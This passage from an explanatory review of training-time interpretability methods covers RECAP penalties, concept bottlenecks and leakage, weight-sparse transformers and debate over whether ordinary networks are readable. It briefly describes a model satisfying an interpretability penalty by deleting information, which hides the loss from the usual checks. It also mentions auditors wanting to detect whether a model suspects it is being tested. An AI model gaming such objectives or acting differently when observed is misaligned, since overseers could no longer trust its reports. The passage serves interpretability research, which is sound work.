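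In the second example, a different penalty pulled the model's activations towards their own reconstructions, which was meant to make the model easier to explain. But suppose an activation is [3, 4] and its reconstruction captures only the first entry, giving [3, 0]. The model can remove the error by changing its activation to [3, 0], which deletes whatever information the second entry held. Something like this happened at every penalty strength Dingeto tried. Newly trained probes could no longer read the content, so the model had not just moved it to another direction. The model's next-token predictions were as good as before, so the usual measure of performance did not reveal the loss. RECAP avoids this problem because the correct answers come from the text, so deleting the content increases the heads' errors.

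The best reply to the objection is to judge the network with tests that played no part in its training. Ross and colleagues tested theirs on images with random shades, and Plumb and colleagues tested theirs with human participants. Dingeto always fits new probes to the finished model rather than relying on the heads' own accuracy.

A new linear probe is a fairly lenient test because it is very similar to the head that shaped the model. RECAP does less well on the stricter test of written descriptions, and worse still on tests of whether the model uses the content. Replacing the activation at the layer that has the heads barely changed the model's behaviour. The chosen content can therefore be easy to read but have almost no effect on what the model does.

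RECAP does better when someone deliberately gives a false description. When Dingeto chose false words to keep the reconstruction score high, a probe on the RECAP model still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while the same kind of probe on the control performed at chance. RECAP gave no advantage for words that had no heads in training. A separate test also loses its value if developers keep adjusting the penalty until the model passes, because the test has then become part of the training.

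### Stated preferences in large language models

There seems to be little published work from 2025 and 2026 that turns a user's stated preference into a penalty for a large language model. The largest model on which Dingeto tested RECAP, Pythia-160M, is tiny by current standards. Researchers still use such penalties in small networks. For example, *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) trains a network to predict cancer patients' survival, with a penalty that keeps it close to a simpler, interpretable model.

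The nearest large example is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes training it for interpretability and language modelling together. The model can trace any group of generated tokens to parts of the prompt, to concepts that people can understand, and to training data. The paper reports that it is competitive with open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute, and that interpretability improves with scale. These are the developer's own results, but if they are correct, the loss of accuracy may be small even for large models. Guide Labs chose the form of the explanations, so Steerling-8B does not show that an individual user's preference could shape a model of this size.

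*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* may look similar, but it does not penalise computations that are hard to describe.

The older penalties would be hard to apply to large language models. Wu and colleagues estimate tree size from all of a network's weights, which is feasible for networks with hundreds of units but not for those with billions of weights. ExpO's main version requires too much computation when there are many inputs, and a 1,000-token prompt enters a large model as millions of numbers. Marking irrelevant inputs is awkward for text, because a word that is irrelevant in one prompt may be essential in the next.

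RECAP's linear heads would be easier to add to a large model, but they need a correct answer for every training example. If the question is whether a word appeared recently, checking the text gives the answer. Nobody has a reliable set of answers for the questions auditors care about most, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested.

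## Building interpretable parts into the network

A developer who wants a firmer guarantee than a penalty provides can build the form of the explanation into the network's structure. The personal essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, by hisku, describes the risk that the developer will learn only after training how much this reduces performance.

### Concept bottlenecks

To build a concept bottleneck, people write a list of concepts. The first part of the network predicts whether each concept applies to the input, and the second part computes the answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on knee x-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. The bird networks had to identify 200 species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The paper reports accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on both tasks.

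Suppose a network of this kind has to tell two similar birds apart, the hairy woodpecker and the downy woodpecker. The hairy woodpecker has a longer beak and usually lacks the black bars on the downy's outer tail feathers. The second part of the network computes

score = 4 × (long beak) − 2 × (barred tail) − 1,

and answers "hairy" if the score is positive. For one photograph, the first part predicts 0.2 for the long beak and 0.3 for the barred tail. The score is −0.8, so the network answers "downy". A user who can see that the beak is long changes the 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 2.4 and changes the answer to "hairy". The correction affects the score because the photograph has no other route to the answer. If the answer were still wrong after the user had corrected both concepts, the fault would have to be in the weights or in the list of concepts.

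### When a concept score carries something else

The second part of the woodpecker network receives exact scores, which can carry more information than the concepts they are named after. Suppose the list also includes "has a beak", and the network scores this 0.91 for downy woodpeckers and 0.99 for hairy ones. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the second part could use the difference to identify the species. This is called leakage, and it makes the explanation misleading. It can also make corrections backfire, because a user who changed 0.91 to 1 on a picture of a downy woodpecker would push the network towards "hairy".

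Leakage arises easily because a concept score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and that distance carries some information about the input's other properties. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even from concepts irrelevant to the task. Random concepts leaked too, and leakage grew as the researchers added more of them.

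In one experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. If all ten digits are equally common and the concepts are strictly yes or no, perfect concept predictions determine the answer for the 4s and 5s, which make up 20% of the digits. The other eight digits, half of them odd, all give the second part of the network the same input, so it can get only half of them right, which adds 40%. The best possible accuracy is therefore 60%, and anything above that comes from leakage.

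The usual test compares the network's accuracy when the second part receives exact scores with its accuracy when it receives only yes or no. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the difference in information as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the exact scores. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the two woodpeckers are equally common, knowing that a bird has a beak leaves one bit of uncertainty about its species. The exact score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit. A tester can also give the second part only the concepts that should matter least, and check whether it does better with the network's scores than with the true labels.

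*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* examined three remedies for leakage: training the concept predictor before considering the task, adding unnamed dimensions for the extra information, and making the concept representations uncorrelated. None prevented it completely. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some networks also have side channels around the bottleneck, and that closing them can make the network much worse at its task. Leakage is often a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete. In that case the developer has to extend the list or accept either lower accuracy or an incomplete explanation.

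### Concept bottlenecks in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds bottlenecks to existing language models. To build a text classifier, the researchers had ChatGPT list concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A small model scored how similar each text was to each concept, and they trained one neuron per concept to match these scores. A final layer with few non-zero weights then chose the class. On four datasets, with 208 to 476 concepts each, accuracy ranged from 0.55 percentage points below an ordinary fine-tuned model to 0.28 points above it.

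One reviewer praised a restaurant's lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model classified the review as negative. When the researchers switched off the "overpriced" neuron, "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" outweighed the rest and the classification became positive. The same change switched the classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate model judged that 79% of these reviews said something was overpriced. For the other 21%, either that model missed the complaint or the neuron was responding to something besides price.

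The second possibility is plausible because the researchers set a concept's training score to zero whenever the concept came from a different class than the text's correct label. A negative review that praised the food would get a zero for "amazing flavors". This trains the concept neurons to track the class as well as the concept. Without this step, accuracy was between one and five points lower. Sun and colleagues credit the improvement to better concept scores, but some of it may be leakage.

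Text generation is harder because no list of concepts covers everything the next word might depend on. The researchers therefore added unnamed neurons beside the named ones. The model could then have used only the unnamed neurons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed neurons, and trained those neurons to make the classifier do no better than chance.

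The researchers tested the result on Llama 3 8B by setting one concept neuron to a high value and checking whether the generated text matched the concept. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing.

| Dataset | Steering success | Steering success without the classifier | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
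| SST2 (film reviews) | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News (news topics) | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The steering results show that the classifier was important. On Yelp, the bottleneck nearly doubled perplexity, though Sun and colleagues call the perplexities similar because garbled text can reach about 500. The concepts were only the datasets' own labels, at most 14 of them. A user can see that the "sport" neuron is active and turn it up, but most of what determines the next word still passes through unnamed neurons, which might also contain the concepts in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

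Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a more ambitious attempt to connect a language model's output to concepts, and the company's claims about it need independent testing. Outsiders can test its performance with ordinary benchmarks. To test the explanations, they would have to suppress a concept, see whether the output changes as the concept's name implies, and check whether the rest of the network still contains the concept.

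### Transformers with most weights at zero

A concept bottleneck is limited by its list of concepts. Another design restricts the connections between neurons and lets the network learn its own concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in 1,000. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

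To test whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave every neuron and channel an on-off switch and held any that were switched off at their average activation. They trained the switches to leave as few neurons and channels on as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer.

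The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. This is good evidence that the model relies on these circuits to perform the task, although Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing activations at their average is an imperfect test.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string has to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

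Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. In 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. In 60 tokens, two brackets give only 0.033, so the circuit should mistake the nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model makes this mistake on long lists. They could also cause the opposite error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the long-list error. Researchers could not have predicted either error from a label such as "tracks nesting depth".

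However, Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also knew which task each circuit performed. The four components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that someone might work out their function without knowing the task. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing its task.

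A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because graphics processors gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

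They suggest using a sparse model to study an ordinary one instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

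A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether single weights can be interpreted on their own. It compares one of OpenAI's sparse models with Pythia-70M, and a sparse model trained on simple stories with its ordinary counterpart. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, a far larger share than in the ordinary models. This suggests that sparsity makes individual weights easier to interpret, as well as whole circuits, though the evidence still comes only from small models.

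### Changing the activation function

Before weight sparsity, researchers tried a much smaller change to the network by replacing the function that each MLP applies to its neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues multiplied each neuron's input by its softmax share. Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Inputs of 4 and 1 get shares of about 0.95 and 0.05, so they become 3.8 and 0.05. The larger input keeps most of its value and the smaller one falls to nearly zero, which makes it harder to spread one feature over many neurons.

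More neurons looked interpretable, but the researchers had to add a normalisation step afterwards to keep the model's performance. Normalisation can enlarge weak values again, so the model may have carried some features in small activations that people inspecting only the strongest ones would miss. In 2023, Bills and colleagues also tried a sparse activation function and found that such changes raised explanation scores. A higher share of readable neurons is therefore encouraging only if the unreadable information has not moved elsewhere.

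Gao and colleagues also limit activations in their models, so that only about one in four is nonzero. This helped when combined with sparse weights, but stricter limits worsened the trade-off between ability and interpretability.

### The argument that ordinary networks are already readable

All of these designs assume that ordinary networks are hard to read. Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project on describing neurons and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons have one main job and that researchers have misread the classic evidence for superposition, though he calls the argument a working hypothesis.

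Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed interpretable. He retrained it with later architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The retrained network had the same size and training data, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. They did not have more mixed neurons, as they should have if networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran out of room.

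He also now thinks that a famous neuron, which activated on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes suppress it. Cammarata describes language-model neurons that grow related offshoots during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

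His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also re-examined 500 random GPT-2 XL neurons and judged about 70% to have one main meaning, whereas he and his colleagues could interpret 1.7% of neurons in 2023.

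The two GPT-2 figures measure different things, because the earlier one counts only neurons whose descriptions scored well. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test, because a person may recognise the theme in its strong activations even when a description fails to predict the weak ones. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects similarly to comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he includes and what he counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

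In reply, Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that the essay might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He also worries that knowing part of what each neuron does can't guarantee a complete understanding, since neurons may mean something different in combination.

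Nanda's first objection is serious because a clever observer can find a theme in almost any set of examples. A simple control would mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and ask the same judges, without telling them about the mixing, whether the examples show one main job. If they often said yes, the 90% would mean little. The results from InceptionV1 are harder to dismiss, because superposition and Cammarata's theory predict different things when a network shrinks. But InceptionV1 is an image model, and a technical companion paper on the language models had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

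### What would show that special designs are needed

Sparse weights could still be useful even if Cammarata's claim is right. He focuses mainly on what each neuron responds to, whereas Gao and colleagues measure how many connections a task requires. A network could have readable neurons and still combine thousands of them to close a quotation mark.

A fair test would compare an ordinary modern network with a weight-sparse one that predicts text equally well. The same researchers or agents would get equal time to explain how each network performs a set of tasks, then use their explanations to predict its answers on unfamiliar inputs, including its mistakes, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists. The testers would also freeze everything the explanation leaves out and check that the behaviour survives. Sparse designs would be necessary for this purpose if the predictions were clearly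 better for the sparse network, and if the gap persisted as the networks grew and the tools for ordinary ones improved. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is some evidence for this, but it covers only simple tasks in small models. If the predictions were equally good, the extra compute would be hard to justify.

Concept bottlenecks need a different test because they are also meant to let people correct the network. Changing a readable neuron in an ordinary network may have no effect if the same information reaches the answer through other neurons. Researchers could correct the same mistaken concept in both kinds of network and count how often the answer changes as it should. A bottleneck would be worth its restrictions if its corrections worked much more reliably, even if every neuron in the ordinary network had a clear meaning.
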